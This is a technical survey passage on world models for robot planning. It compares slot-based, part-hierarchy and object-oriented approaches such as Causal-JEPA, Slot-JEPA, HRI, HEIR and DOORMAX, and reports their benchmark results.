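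The simplest way to satisfy the equation is to give every object in the library its own slot, but the number of messages then grows with N². Zhao and colleagues proved that K slots are enough if the predictions don't depend on the order of the slots and the model consistently assigns each object and its action to the same slot. The proof uses the MDP homomorphisms of Ravindran and Barto to translate actions. In one test environment, based on the game Rush Hour, cars move relative to the way they face, so "right" means west for a car facing south.

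Their model, HOWM, learns the assignment from experience. The table compares it with two versions of C-SWM on scenes of five shapes that never appeared together in training. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true next image, so 100% means the true image always ranked first.

| Model, predicting 5 steps ahead | Library of 10 | Library of 20 | Library of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
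| One slot per library object | 99.9% | 99.9% | out of memory |
| Five slots, learned assignment (HOWM) | 84.2% | 75.1% | 81.8% |
| Five slots, no assignment | 17.9% | 27.0% | 64.8% |

The model without an assignment did almost perfectly on its training scenes, so its low scores come from the new combinations. HOWM recovers most of the drop in scores and, with 20 objects, uses less than half the memory of the exact model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to Slot Attention, which sometimes misses an object and so spoils all later predictions.

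The symmetry holds only if all objects follow the same rules once the model has translated their actions, so it fails for a mug that slides and a wine glass that tips. The theory also requires the agent to have encountered every object in training, and Zhao and colleagues treat unseen objects as a separate problem.

### Learning how objects affect one another

A model that keeps objects separate may still fail to learn how they interact. An object's recent positions are usually enough to predict its next one, so the predictor can achieve a low error while ignoring the other objects' slots. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec et al., 2026) removes this shortcut by hiding some of the slots during training.

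Causal-JEPA starts from slots that a frozen encoder extracts from several consecutive frames. For each selected object, training hides the slot in every past frame except the earliest, which the predictor uses to identify the missing object. A transformer predicts the hidden slots and all future slots, and the loss is the squared error over both. If the hidden slot belongs to a block that a gripper is pushing, the gripper's movements are the best evidence of where the block went. During planning, the trained model receives all past slots.

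Nam and colleagues define a hidden slot's influence neighbourhood as the smallest set of other variables that carries all the available information about the hidden object. They prove that the best possible predictor of the slot must use every variable in this set. The result follows almost directly from the definition. It shows that the training objective rewards attention to interactions, but not that a particular network will learn them. They also say that they use "causal" to mean stable patterns of prediction, not identified causes. *Do-JEPA* (2026), which re-implements their method, notes that interventions can identify hidden causal variables where observation alone cannot. Hiding a slot from the predictor changes nothing in the scene, so it is not an intervention in that sense.

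CLEVRER is a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Its counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something in the scene had been different. Masking four slots raised accuracy on these questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different slot encoder, masking two slots raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but masking four lowered it to 34.1%, so the right number of slots to mask depends on the encoder.

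Nam and colleagues also tested planning on PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a target position. They compared Causal-JEPA with DINO-WM, which has no slots and predicts the DINOv2 features of all 196 patches in an image. The first row of the table is DINO-WM, and the other rows use slots built from the same DINOv2 features.

| Model | Numbers per frame | Success on PushT |
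|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 768 | 60.7% |
| Slots with Causal-JEPA's predictor, no masking | 768 | 76.0% |
| Causal-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

Replacing patches with slots made planning much worse until the predictor and its training changed as well. With those changes, Causal-JEPA planned nearly as well as DINO-WM while using about 1% as many numbers to represent the scene. It took 673 seconds to plan for 50 test cases, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

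Other researchers build the interactions into the predictor. FIOC-WM, described by Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, splits each object's state into a constant part c, such as its colour, mass and friction, and a changing part d, such as its position and speed. Leaving out random noise, the next value of d for object i is

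dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ), summed over the objects j that are interacting with i.

The model learns a graph that specifies which pairs of objects interact at each moment. Most pairs do not. An upper-level policy chooses the next interaction and a lower-level policy carries it out. To heat water, for example, the robot's arm first has to interact with the kettle, and then the kettle has to interact with the stove.

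On Libero, a set of simulated household tasks, FIOC-WM succeeded in 81% of trials on single tasks and 70% on new combinations. When Feng and colleagues replaced the learned graph with one where every object always affects every other, the rates fell to 63% and 52%. Both fell by 18 points, so the learned graph helped as much on single tasks as on new combinations. Removing the two-level policy instead lowered the rates more, to 58% and 42%. Feng and colleagues say that their interaction models generalise mainly to object categories seen in training.

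### How good the slots have to be

Causal-JEPA planned well even though its encoder, VideoSAUR, often split objects between slots or mixed them with the background. This is surprising if the good planning comes from dividing the scene into objects. To investigate, Nazirjonov and colleagues saved a SlotContrast encoder at several stages of training, while its masks were still improving. They trained the same type of predictor on each version and used the same planner throughout.

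Planning success on PushT rose with mask quality. Its correlation was 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mean best overlap. Once the masks were good, improving them further made little difference. This is strong evidence that better-trained slots help, but better masks may not be the only reason, because the slots' contents probably improved over the same period.

The correlation was much weaker on a second task, in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube. The mask scores were high from the start because the arm is large and easy to separate, while the cube, which matters for the task, is small. The task is also poor at distinguishing models, since random actions succeed 48% of the time.

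Nazirjonov and colleagues then tested whether good slots still need Causal-JEPA's additional training. They varied the number of masked slots and whether the model received the pusher's position as numbers. The table gives success rates on PushT.

| Encoder | Pusher's position given | No slots masked | One masked | Two masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
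| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

With the better encoder, SlotContrast, the plain model reached 84.7%, about the same as VideoSAUR with both additions. Masking helped only when the slots were poor and the model also received the pusher's position. Without the position, masking hurt performance with both encoders. Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that masking taught the model to rely on the position readings rather than on how objects affect each other. These results are compatible with the gains on CLEVRER, where questions depend on collisions among several objects, since PushT has only one pusher and one block. Part of SlotContrast's advantage may come from its use of features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2.

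### Planning without objects

The main objection to slot-based world models is that DINO-WM does well without slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues compared DINO-WM with their own model and with LeWM, which represents the whole image as one vector and trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels. They trained each model on one version of a task, then changed one detail at a time and tested the model without further training.

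When the pusher, block or goal on PushT changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three, especially LeWM. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original performance under every change. LeWM handled a new cube colour or size, but its performance fell close to that of random actions when the background or camera angle changed.

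Both robust models rely on frozen features from networks trained on huge numbers of images. These features change little when a block turns from grey to red, which would explain the robustness without any reference to objects. The slot model had at most a small advantage, and it used the newer DINOv3 features. Unlike the others, LeWM lacks pretrained features and uses a single vector, so the comparison can't show which difference made it fragile.

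Supporters of slots can reply that the slot model achieves the same robustness with a much smaller state. The timings from Causal-JEPA show how much time this saves a planner that runs its predictor tens of thousands of times. LeWM shows that a compact state does not require objects, but its state was not robust. Testing a model that compresses frozen patch features to the size of a few slots, without dividing the scene into objects, would settle whether a state needs objects to be both compact and robust.

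Ferdinand Kapl and co-workers included such a control in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, though they tested question answering on still images. They trained on 80% ("easy"), 40% ("medium") or 20% ("hard") of all possible objects and tested on the held-out combinations of properties. A transformer learned to answer questions from one of three inputs: 256 DINOv2 patches, seven slots built from those patches, or seven vectors that a learned attention layer extracted from them. The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations in CLEVRTex, a set of rendered scenes with varied materials.

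| Transformer | Input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 256 patches | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 layers | 7 slots | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| 2 layers | 7 compressed vectors | 68.3% | 54.0% | 47.7% |
| 5 layers | 256 patches | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| 5 layers | 7 slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| 5 layers | 7 compressed vectors | 78.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% |

Slots beat the compressed vectors in every column, so their advantage does not come only from size. Compared with the full set of patches, slots helped most when the transformer was small. On the other two image sets, the small transformer gained at most 1.6 points from slots, and the large one did slightly better with patches in most cases.

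Slots also need less data. On another of the image sets, with the large transformer and the most varied training objects, patches overtook slots only when Kapl and colleagues used all 40,000 training images. Variety mattered more than quantity for both slots and patches. About 16,000 images from the most varied set generally worked as well as 40,000 from the next most varied set. This matters for robots because recording actions is expensive.

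Even with a perfect description of a scene, a network may handle new combinations poorly, so some of the difficulty does not come from vision. When Kapl and colleagues gave the transformer the true properties of every object, it was nearly perfect after easy training but struggled to reach 80% after hard training.

### Predicting where each object goes

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, keep the slots constant and predict only their masks. A mug's slot stores what the mug looks like, and a mask shows where it is at each moment. The model approximates the feature vector of patch n at time t as

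Z(t, n) ≈ Σ m(t, k, n) sₖ, summed over all slots k,

where sₖ is the fixed slot and m(t, k, n) is the share of the patch that belongs to it. The goal picture uses the same slots, so the planner does not need to match them. With 16 slots, the description needs about 2.5% as many numbers as the patch features.

Masks also allow a better measure of distance from the goal. If the mug's current mask does not overlap its mask in the goal picture, comparing the masks patch by patch gives the same difference whether the mug is three quarters of the image width away or one quarter. A planner's score therefore doesn't improve as the mug moves closer until the masks overlap. Slot-JEPA adds a transport cost, which is the minimum total of area times squared distance needed to move one mask onto the other. This cost falls from 0.5625 to 0.0625 per unit of area as the mug moves from three quarters of the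 image width away to one quarter. The version Wen and colleagues use also lets area appear or vanish at a fixed penalty rate, since the gripper may hide part of the mug.

One branch of the predictor models each slot's own movement, and another models interactions. The predictor also stores earlier steps from the same environment in memory, each as the masks before and after an action. For each prediction, it draws some stored steps that resemble the current situation and a few at random.

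Wen and colleagues trained Slot-JEPA on ordinary internet videos, then froze the encoder and the division into slots and retrained only the predictor for each new task. DINO-WM also reuses a frozen encoder, but each of its predictors has to learn which patches belong together. Wen and colleagues compared Slot-JEPA with V-JEPA 2.1, a video model that predicts patch features, on 108 robot arm planning cases. They also tested a version of V-JEPA 2.1 that used their new predictor and its memory.

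| Model | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 72% | 63% | 20% | 0% | 35% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with the new predictor | 89% | 73% | 43% | 40% | 58% |
| Slot-JEPA | 100% | 90% | 83% | 77% | 86% |

The new predictor accounts for 23 points of Slot-JEPA's 51-point overall lead, and slots with their transport cost account for the other 28. Slot-JEPA leads even though the planner gave the patch models the true target position until the gripper was within 30 cm of it. Wen and colleagues also compared each model's distance from the goal, computed from real images, with the gripper's physical distance. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.89 for Slot-JEPA, depending on the camera, and between 0.35 and 0.53 for V-JEPA 2.1. The patch models therefore had a poor measure of progress even when they did not have to predict anything.

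This is the best evidence so far that slots help a robot plan. However, it does not show how much of the benefit comes from representing objects and how much from the transport cost, which needs masks but not necessarily masks of whole objects.

### New shapes

Unfamiliar shapes remain a problem. In Nazirjonov and colleagues' tests, every model failed when the pusher or block on PushT had a new shape, such as an L or a square in place of the T. A red T moves exactly like a grey one, so a model whose features ignore colour can reuse its old predictions. But an L turns differently from a T when pushed at the same spot, and training on Ts alone does not teach the model how.

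Slots may also preserve shape poorly. Feng and colleagues found that grouping DINOv2 features into slots generally made position and speed easier to recover with a simple linear model, but made colour and shape harder to recover. They had to train a separate component to restore the lost information.

Slot-JEPA's masks show an object's outline directly, and it did better than three other models on a version of PushT with unseen shapes. Given only a goal picture, it succeeded in 58% of 50 cases, compared with 46% for V-JEPA 2.1, 30% for LeWM and 28% for DINO-WM. When V-JEPA 2.1 also received the pusher's goal state as numbers, it reached 54%, only two cases fewer than Slot-JEPA.

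Most of the improvement seems to come from the new predictor. When Wen and colleagues kept the slots and the transport cost but used a conventional predictor, success on unseen shapes fell to 40%, below the 46% that V-JEPA 2.1 achieved with patches. The new predictor can use a record of how the unfamiliar block responded to earlier pushes, without any change to its weights. Predicting later pushes from this record is easier than predicting the first one.

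Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a slot can hold several objects or only part of one, which limits reasoning about particular components and points of contact. A T and an L each consist of two bars. Slot-JEPA is not designed to represent the bars separately, so it has no direct way to apply what it learned from pushing one bar of the T to the corresponding bar of the L.

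## Predicting motion with a hierarchy of parts

The two bars of a T-shaped block always move together. A cabinet with a drawer is harder to predict, because the drawer moves whenever the cabinet moves and can also slide on its own. A world model with one slot for the whole cabinet has to fit both motions into one vector. A model with separate slots for the cabinet and the drawer has to learn that the cabinet carries the drawer. A part hierarchy can supply this knowledge in advance. Each part inherits the motion of its parent, the larger part or object it belongs to, and adds a local motion of its own. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested part slots only on still images, which cannot show this advantage.

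### A cabinet and its drawer

In an example floor plan measured in centimetres, x points right and y points up the page, the direction the cabinet's front faces. A robot pushes the cabinet 30 cm to the left while the drawer slides out 10 cm.

| Part | Parent | Motion across the floor | Local motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | none | (−30, 0) | (−30, 0) |
| Drawer | cabinet | (−30, 10) | (0, 10) |
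| Drawer handle | drawer | (−30, 10) | (0, 0) |

A part's motion across the floor is its parent's motion plus its local motion, which is its motion relative to the parent. Local motions are easier to predict because they are simpler. A cabinet's rails only let its drawer slide in and out, so one number describes the drawer's local motion wherever the cabinet goes. The handle is fixed to the drawer, so it has no local motion. If a robot has practised ten pushes of the cabinet and ten drawer openings, the drawer can move across the floor in 100 ways, but the model only has to learn ten local motions for the cabinet and ten for the drawer.

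Simple addition stops working when the cabinet turns. Suppose the cabinet's centre starts at (0, 0) and the drawer's at (0, 20), and the push also turns the cabinet a quarter turn anticlockwise. The drawer now slides out to the left and ends up at (−60, 0). It has moved by (−60, −20), whereas adding the two motions would give (−30, 10). The model therefore has to combine poses, which are positions together with orientations. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ArtKit*, write the pose of part k as

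Tₖ = T_parent · Jₖ(qₖ),

where Jₖ is the movement that the joint allows and qₖ is a single number, a distance for a drawer or an angle for a hinged door.

When a part moves, it can carry its child parts along, and their inertia then makes it harder to move. Suppose a cabinet weighs 20 kg and its drawer, which slides without friction, weighs 5 kg. A robot that pushes the cabinet sideways has to accelerate 25 kg, because the rails drag the drawer along. If it pushes the cabinet straight back, along the rails, it accelerates only 20 kg, because the drawer stays where it is. A model therefore needs to know about the drawer to predict how the cabinet responds to a push. Roboticists calculate this with the Articulated Body Algorithm, which works from the tips of the tree of parts to its base. At each joint, it subtracts the child's inertia along the directions in which the joint can move freely,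 then adds the rest to the parent's inertia (Shin, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Articulated-Body Dynamics Network*).

### Finding the tree in pairs of video frames

In early work on learning such trees, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Parts, Structure, and Dynamics*, trained a model, PSD, on unlabelled pairs of video frames. PSD splits an image into at most 32 layers, ideally one for each type of part. For each layer, it turns one random number into a small filter, which it uses to compute a map Lₖ of that part's local motion. The full motion of part k is

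Gₖ = Lₖ + Σ Sᵢₖ Lᵢ, summed over all i other than k,

where Sᵢₖ is 1 if part i is an ancestor of part k and 0 otherwise. During training, Sᵢₖ can take any value between 0 and 1, and rounding it afterwards gives the tree. PSD then draws the next frame by moving the parts. In training, the numbers for each layer come from the real optical flow between the two frames.

The loss measures errors in the flow and the next frame and penalizes the use of many layers. Training first treats all parts as independent, then adds a penalty on the total size of the local motions, Σ ‖Lₖ‖, and learns S. The cabinet example shows why this penalty produces a tree. If we ignore the areas of the parts, the penalty for independent motions is 30 for the cabinet plus about 31.6 for the drawer, or 61.6. Making the drawer a child of the cabinet reduces it to 30 + 10 = 40. Making the cabinet a child of the drawer gives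 41.6, so this pair of frames hardly distinguishes parent from child. The difference is clearer in a pair where the drawer slides out of a stationary cabinet, because the penalty is 10 for the right tree and 20 for the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues tested PSD on moving shapes, handwritten digits, an Atari basketball game and videos of people exercising. In the shapes data, circles moved diagonally, while squares and triangles moved with the circles and also moved vertically or horizontally. The table compares the intersection over union scores of PSD's masks with those of two earlier methods, NEM and R-NEM, which group pixels into objects.

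| Test | PSD | R-NEM | NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 0.935 | 0.540 | 0.368 |
| Squares | 0.816 | 0.559 | 0.457 |
| Triangles | 0.905 | 0.583 | 0.348 |
| People, overall score for body parts | 0.474 | 0.276 | 0.251 |

The comparison puts R-NEM at a disadvantage because it needs longer videos. Xu and colleagues gave it the same two frames repeatedly, and it did much better in a separate test with 20 different frames. On people, PSD's masks were good for the torso (0.697) but poor for the right leg (0.336), and only 30 hand-labelled images were available to check them. The part hierarchy was sensible, placing the legs and upper torso under the full torso and the arm under the upper torso.

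In the basketball game, PSD made the ball a child of the attacking player, because the ball always moved with him. A ball isn't part of a player under either of Winston and colleagues' tests for components. PSD's tree records what carries what, which is more useful for prediction than a list of parts, but only while those relationships hold. PSD uses the same matrix S for every image in a dataset, so it can't represent the change when the other player steals the ball.

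PSD also takes no actions as input. Given one image, it produces random motions like those in its training videos, so an agent could not use it to compare the effects of a push and a pull.

### Messages up, across and down

A tree also reduces communication between parts. C-SWM, for example, computes a message for every pair of objects, so treating every part as an object would make the number of pairs grow quickly. For four objects with four parts each, the numbers of directed connections are as follows.

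| Connections | Number |
|---|---|
| Every part to every other part | 16 × 15 = 240 |
| Tree: between parts of the same object | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 |
| Tree: between objects | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Tree: up and down, including a root for the whole scene | 2 × (16 + 4) = 40 |
| Tree: total | 100 |

The saving grows with the scene. Ten objects with ten parts each need 9,900 connections without a tree and 1,210 with one.

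Stanić, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Hierarchical Relational Inference*, built a model, HRI, with this layout of 16 leaves, four middle nodes and a root. An image network produces a 4 × 4 grid of vectors for the leaves, then combines neighbouring ones into the middle nodes and those into the root. A second network examines the last ten states of each pair of nodes and decides whether the two are related. Each node then starts with its own vector e, and HRI updates the vectors in three phases:

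1. Up: e_p ← e_p + f_up(e_p, vectors of p's children).
2. Across: eᵢ ← eᵢ + f_across(eᵢ, vectors of i's siblings).
3. Down: e_c ← e_c + f_down(e_c, vector of c's parent).

The functions share their weights and also receive the inferred relations. HRI processes the levels in order, so information from every leaf reaches the root in the first phase, and information from the root reaches every leaf in the third. Finally, a small network predicts the change in each node's state from that node's vector. The first phase can pass information about the drawer's resistance up to the cabinet, and the third can pass information about the cabinet's motion back down. HRI has to learn what the messages should contain, whereas the Articulated Body Algorithm specifies it.

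Stanić and colleagues first tested HRI on simulated balls connected by springs in a random three-level hierarchy. They trained on 500,000 sequences of 50 steps and compared HRI with Neural Relational Inference (NRI), which infers relations but has no built-in hierarchy, and with an LSTM, an ordinary recurrent network. HRI predicted best, followed by NRI, and HRI's lead grew with longer forecasts. Giving NRI the true connections closed only part of the gap, so passing messages by level helped too. When the models had to infer one set of connections for a whole sequence, instead of a new set at each step, NRI did about 74% worse and HRI about 5% worse.

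HRI's advantage was smaller when the models had to work from images. Stanić and colleagues drew only the leaves, so HRI had to infer the hidden middle balls and root. It still did best, but a version of NRI that used just the leaves was only slightly worse. HRI's lead was also smaller on drawings of human joints, where people often sat still or moved a single joint. On raw videos of people walking, boxing or waving, HRI's forecasts kept the limbs recognizable, while the LSTM's lost the shape of the body.

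HRI does not fully achieve the saving in the table, because it looks for relations in all 420 ordered pairs of its 21 nodes. A version that checked only the tree's 100 connections did worse on the larger spring systems and equally well on the smaller ones. A drawback of the tree is that when a teapot's spout knocks against a mug's handle, the effect has to travel through the single vectors for the teapot and the mug. Contact between parts of different objects matters a lot to a robot, and Stanić and colleagues list interactions between objects as future work.

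### Learning a tree for each recording

Zheng, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *HEIR*, learn a separate tree for each recording. Let Δ contain the motion of every element, such as a tracked point, between two frames. Their equation is

Δ = HΔ + δ,

where δ contains the local motions and Hᵢⱼ is 1 if element j is the parent of element i. Substituting the equation into itself gives Δ = δ + Hδ + H²δ + …, in which each further term adds the local motion of an ancestor one level higher. PSD stores all the ancestors of each part, while HEIR stores only direct parents and allows a tree of any depth.

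For each element, a network estimates the probability that each of its nearest neighbours is its parent. Training samples trees from these probabilities and penalizes the reconstruction error and the size of the local motion δ. Without the penalty on δ, the model could treat every motion as local and ignore the hierarchy.

Zheng and colleagues tested HEIR on eleven points moving along a line. One point stayed still, one swung slowly, one followed the slow point with an extra, faster swing, and the others copied one of the two swinging points. Of the 10¹⁰ ways to assign parents, 50 fit the motion, because points that move alike can swap places in the tree. HEIR found a valid tree in 73% of 1,000 training runs. On a simulated star with planets and moons, it found the only correct tree in every run without noise and in 73.6% with noise. For this test, the researchers built in some knowledge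 of orbits by penalizing changes in a moon's distance from its planet but not its rotation around it.

HEIR can also edit three-dimensional scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are small blurred ellipsoids that together look like an object. A user drags a part, and everything below it in the tree follows. HEIR beat an earlier editing method on all four scenes that Zheng and colleagues scored. However, the scores measure how closely the edited picture resembles the original, so a method can score well by changing little. HEIR can explain a motion only after observing it, so it does not predict the next state.

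ArtKit applies a similar idea to household objects and robot hands filmed with a depth camera. For each pair of touching parts, it measures how well a single hinge or slide explains the motion of one relative to the other. It then connects the parts into the tree with the smallest total misfit. Yuan and colleagues tested it on rendered videos of 60 household objects, most with chains of joints. The estimated directions of the joint axes had an average error of 8.1 degrees, against 25.0 for the best earlier method. For robot hands and grippers with up to 20 joints, the error was 24.7 degrees against 54.7. On real recordings, it was 32.5 degrees against 40.3. The user has to tell ArtKit how many moving parts the object has. A physics simulator can use the output to predict the effects of actions.

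### Models that include actions

A learned model that predicts the effects of actions through a hierarchy is SoMA, a simulator for soft objects. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoMA*, represent a rope, doll, cloth or T-shirt as Gaussian splats and group nearby splats into clusters, then clusters into larger ones. The simulator works out the forces on each splat from gravity, the table and the nearby gripper. It adds up the forces from gravity and the table for the clusters, predicts how each cluster moves and turns, and passes the motion down. With one level of clusters, the new position of a splat is

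x = x_cluster + F (X − X_cluster),

where X and X_cluster are the starting positions and F is a matrix, predicted by the network, that can rotate and stretch the cluster. This is the cabinet's rule with stretching in place of a joint.

Huang and colleagues recorded 30 to 40 sequences of a robot handling each object and kept 30% for testing. The table shows results for new actions on the rope, cloth and doll. PhysTwin fits the parameters of a conventional physics model to the recordings, and GausSim is an earlier neural simulator that also uses Gaussian splats.

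| Simulator | Similarity to the real images (PSNR, higher is better) | Relative error in depth |
|---|---|---|
| SoMA | 32.9 | 11.2% |
| GausSim | 31.3 | 14.3% |
| PhysTwin | 26.5 | 12.8% |

SoMA is good evidence that a hierarchical model can predict the effects of new actions, but not that the hierarchy is responsible. Huang and colleagues removed several components to measure their contributions, but did not test SoMA without clusters. Cruse would call the clusters pieces rather than parts, since they have no particular function.

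Several other 2026 models that use actions treat each object as a single rigid body. *Learning Action-Conditional and Object-Centric Gaussian Splatting World Models for Rigid Objects* (Kreber, Mack and Stueckler, 2026) and *ORD-WM* (2026) predict one shift and rotation for each object, while *SCOUT* (2026) predicts only a shift. These models would have to represent a cabinet and its drawer either as one solid block or as two separate objects. *HCLSM* (2026) uses "hierarchical" to mean a hierarchy of timescales over object slots, not a hierarchy of parts.

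A robot can also open a drawer without a tree of parts. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports that a real robot arm opened and closed drawers from a single goal image, using models trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings. The arm succeeded because it planned at two timescales, since the same kind of model failed when it planned at only one. An agent with enough experience of drawers may not need an explicit tree.

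The best evidence that a tree of parts helps an agent act comes from robot bodies, where designers know the tree exactly. Shin and colleagues built the upward pass of the Articulated Body Algorithm into a policy network, with learned numbers in place of real masses. On four simulated walking robots, its average final score was 0.83 to 0.86, depending on the type of average. A graph network that was given the same tree but had to learn what to pass along it scored 0.74 to 0.76, although the margins of error overlap. The policy also worked on two real robots. It chooses actions directly and predicts no future states, so these results are evidence that the tree helps with control, but they don't test whether it helps a world model.

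### Where a tree of parts fails

HRI's hierarchy always has three levels, but a spoon in a tray in a drawer in a cabinet needs four. Stanić and colleagues suggest building more levels than necessary and letting the network leave unneeded connections unused, but they did not test this. HEIR avoids this limit, but it allows only one parent for each element, so it cannot represent a tray that two people carry together.

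The spoon causes a second problem because it is loose. If the robot opens the drawer slowly, the spoon moves with it. If the robot jerks the drawer open, the spoon stays behind until the back of the tray hits it. While the spoon stays behind, its local motion has to cancel the motion it inherits, so the tree makes the prediction more complicated.

Cloth has no joints, and when a robot folds a T-shirt's sleeve over its front, the parts that touch may share only a distant ancestor in a tree. Particle models avoid this problem by connecting particles that are close together. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such simulator that handles fluids, solids and soft materials with the same method. *AIM* (2026), a simulator of soft objects driven by external control points, connects particles within a fixed distance of each other and also keeps a scored list of pairs from earlier steps.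 Such models lose the efficiency of a tree, but their connections can change.

Parts can also change parents. A robot might lift the lid off a pot, then hold the lid still while pushing the pot 30 cm to the left. A tree that still treats the lid as a child of the pot predicts that the lid will move 30 cm too. HEIR and ArtKit make this error if they learn one tree for a recording that includes the lifting. HRI infers relations again at each step, but it uses the parts' positions in the image to decide which ones could belong together, so it may group a hand reaching into the pot with the pot. We can't tell from the spring tests how well HRI handles such changes, because the springs between the balls stay the same throughout each sequence.

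The evidence for transfer to new objects is also limited. Xu and colleagues trained PSD on images with at most two squares and found that it could pick out three, but all the squares in an image moved identically. HRI still outperformed the other models on systems with fewer balls than in training, and its human videos showed new people performing familiar actions. SoMA was tested on new actions but not on new objects. Of the four kinds of novelty, these tests mostly cover new arrangements, with some new appearances and shapes.

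HEIR and ArtKit learn an object's tree from scratch, so they can handle an unfamiliar kind of object, but only after something has moved its parts. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a truck whose shovel stays still throughout the recording, so HEIR has no evidence that the shovel can move. An agent that sees a desk for the first time has the same problem with the drawers, and neither method lets it reuse what it learned from the cabinet.

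## One set of transition rules for each kind of object

An object class is a set of objects that the model treats as having the same attributes and the same transition model. If an agent stores what it has learned about how a cabinet's drawers slide under the class "drawer", it can use that to predict how the drawers of a desk it has never seen will move. Classes are a compromise between separate rules for every object, which make the agent learn about each one from scratch, and one set of rules for all objects. C-SWM uses the same two networks for all objects, so any difference between a mug that slides and a wine glass that tips has to come from the vectors that describe them.

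### Objects, attributes and effects

Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the object-oriented MDP, a Markov decision process whose state is made up of the states of its objects. Each object belongs to one class, which determines its attributes, such as position. An object's state is the values of its attributes.

Their main example is Taxi, a standard test in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. It has four classes: taxi, passenger, destination and wall. The taxi, passenger and destination have coordinates x and y, and the passenger has a further attribute for being in the taxi. Each of the 26 walls has a position. The designer also supplies relations between classes, such as touchN(taxi, wall), which is true when a wall lies directly north of the taxi. A rule then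 links an action and a condition to an effect:

- Action "north", with a wall to the north: nothing changes.
- Action "north", with no wall to the north: y increases by 1.

Two rules here cover every cell and every wall of the grid, whereas a conventional model has to learn separately for each cell whether the taxi can move north from it.

The agent learns effects and their conditions by comparing cases. In one example, the taxi drives east from x = 2 to x = 3, and then to x = 4. The algorithm, DOORMAX, keeps the effect "add 1 to x" because it fits both moves, and discards "set x to 3" because it fits only the first. There was a wall to the west of the taxi before the first move but not before the second, so DOORMAX removes the west wall from the condition for driving east. There was a wall to the north both times, so the north wall stays in the condition until the taxi drives east with no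 wall there.

For each combination of action, attribute and type of effect, DOORMAX needs at most about nk + k + 1 corrections before its predictions are always right. Here n is the number of yes-or-no facts that a condition can contain (seven in Taxi) and k is the largest number of different effects. The size of the grid does not appear in the formula. However, the bound does not count steps on which nothing changes, and in the worst case the agent may take exponentially many of them.

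Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored-Rmax, which is given in advance which variables depend on which, but has to learn the effect of a move separately for each position. The table shows how many steps each agent took to learn an optimal policy.

| Algorithm | 5 × 5 grid, 500 states | 10 × 10 grid, 7,200 states | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55 times |
| Factored-Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 times |

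DOORMAX reduces the experience needed, but its computing time per step grew 21-fold on the larger grid, where it was hardly faster than the competing method. It also requires an environment where every action has a single outcome. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) relaxes this requirement by letting a condition lead to a probability distribution over effects.

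Class-level conditions can also be too vague. Suppose a robot pushes a mug towards a wall. "The gripper touches a mug" and "a mug touches a wall" are both true if the gripper touches one mug and a different mug stands against the wall, but the pushed mug will still move. *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) uses deictic conditions, which describe other objects by their relation to a particular one, as in "the wall behind this mug". This framework can efficiently learn a broader range of tasks and transfer a transition model without further training.

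### Sixteen rules instead of 400

*Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (2018) uses a simpler form of the object-oriented MDP, which makes it easy to count how many fewer transition functions are needed when objects of the same class share them. It has one function for each class, used when an object is on its own, and one for each pair of classes, used when two objects interact.

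Suppose a kitchen holds five mugs, five wine glasses, five teapots and five spoons. An agent that learns a separate collision rule for every ordered pair of objects, including each object paired with itself, needs 20 × 20 = 400 rules. With one rule for every ordered pair of classes, it needs 4 × 4 = 16, and it can learn each from about 25 times as many collisions. Adding another object from one of the four classes requires 41 more rules in the first case and none in the second.

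When a new mug appears, the agent therefore only has to recognize it as a mug and read off its attributes. In *Plug and Play, Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, a new object inherits the attributes of its class. Recognition is the harder part, and most of this research leaves it to the designer or to a separate program. If a handleless cup is classified as a mug, the agent will confidently apply the rule for hooking a finger through the handle.

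Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, tested how their model, OOCDM, handles changes in the number of objects. OOCDM shares predictors within each class and learns which attributes influence which. To decide whether a monster's position affects a mouse's health, it compares its predictions with and without that input and keeps the link if the difference exceeds a threshold. One decision covers all monsters and all mice, so the time needed to find the links barely increases as objects are added. In a simple test environment, it took 2.1 seconds with two blocks and 2.2 seconds with ten. An earlier method that tests each variable separately took 1.4 and 15.6 seconds.

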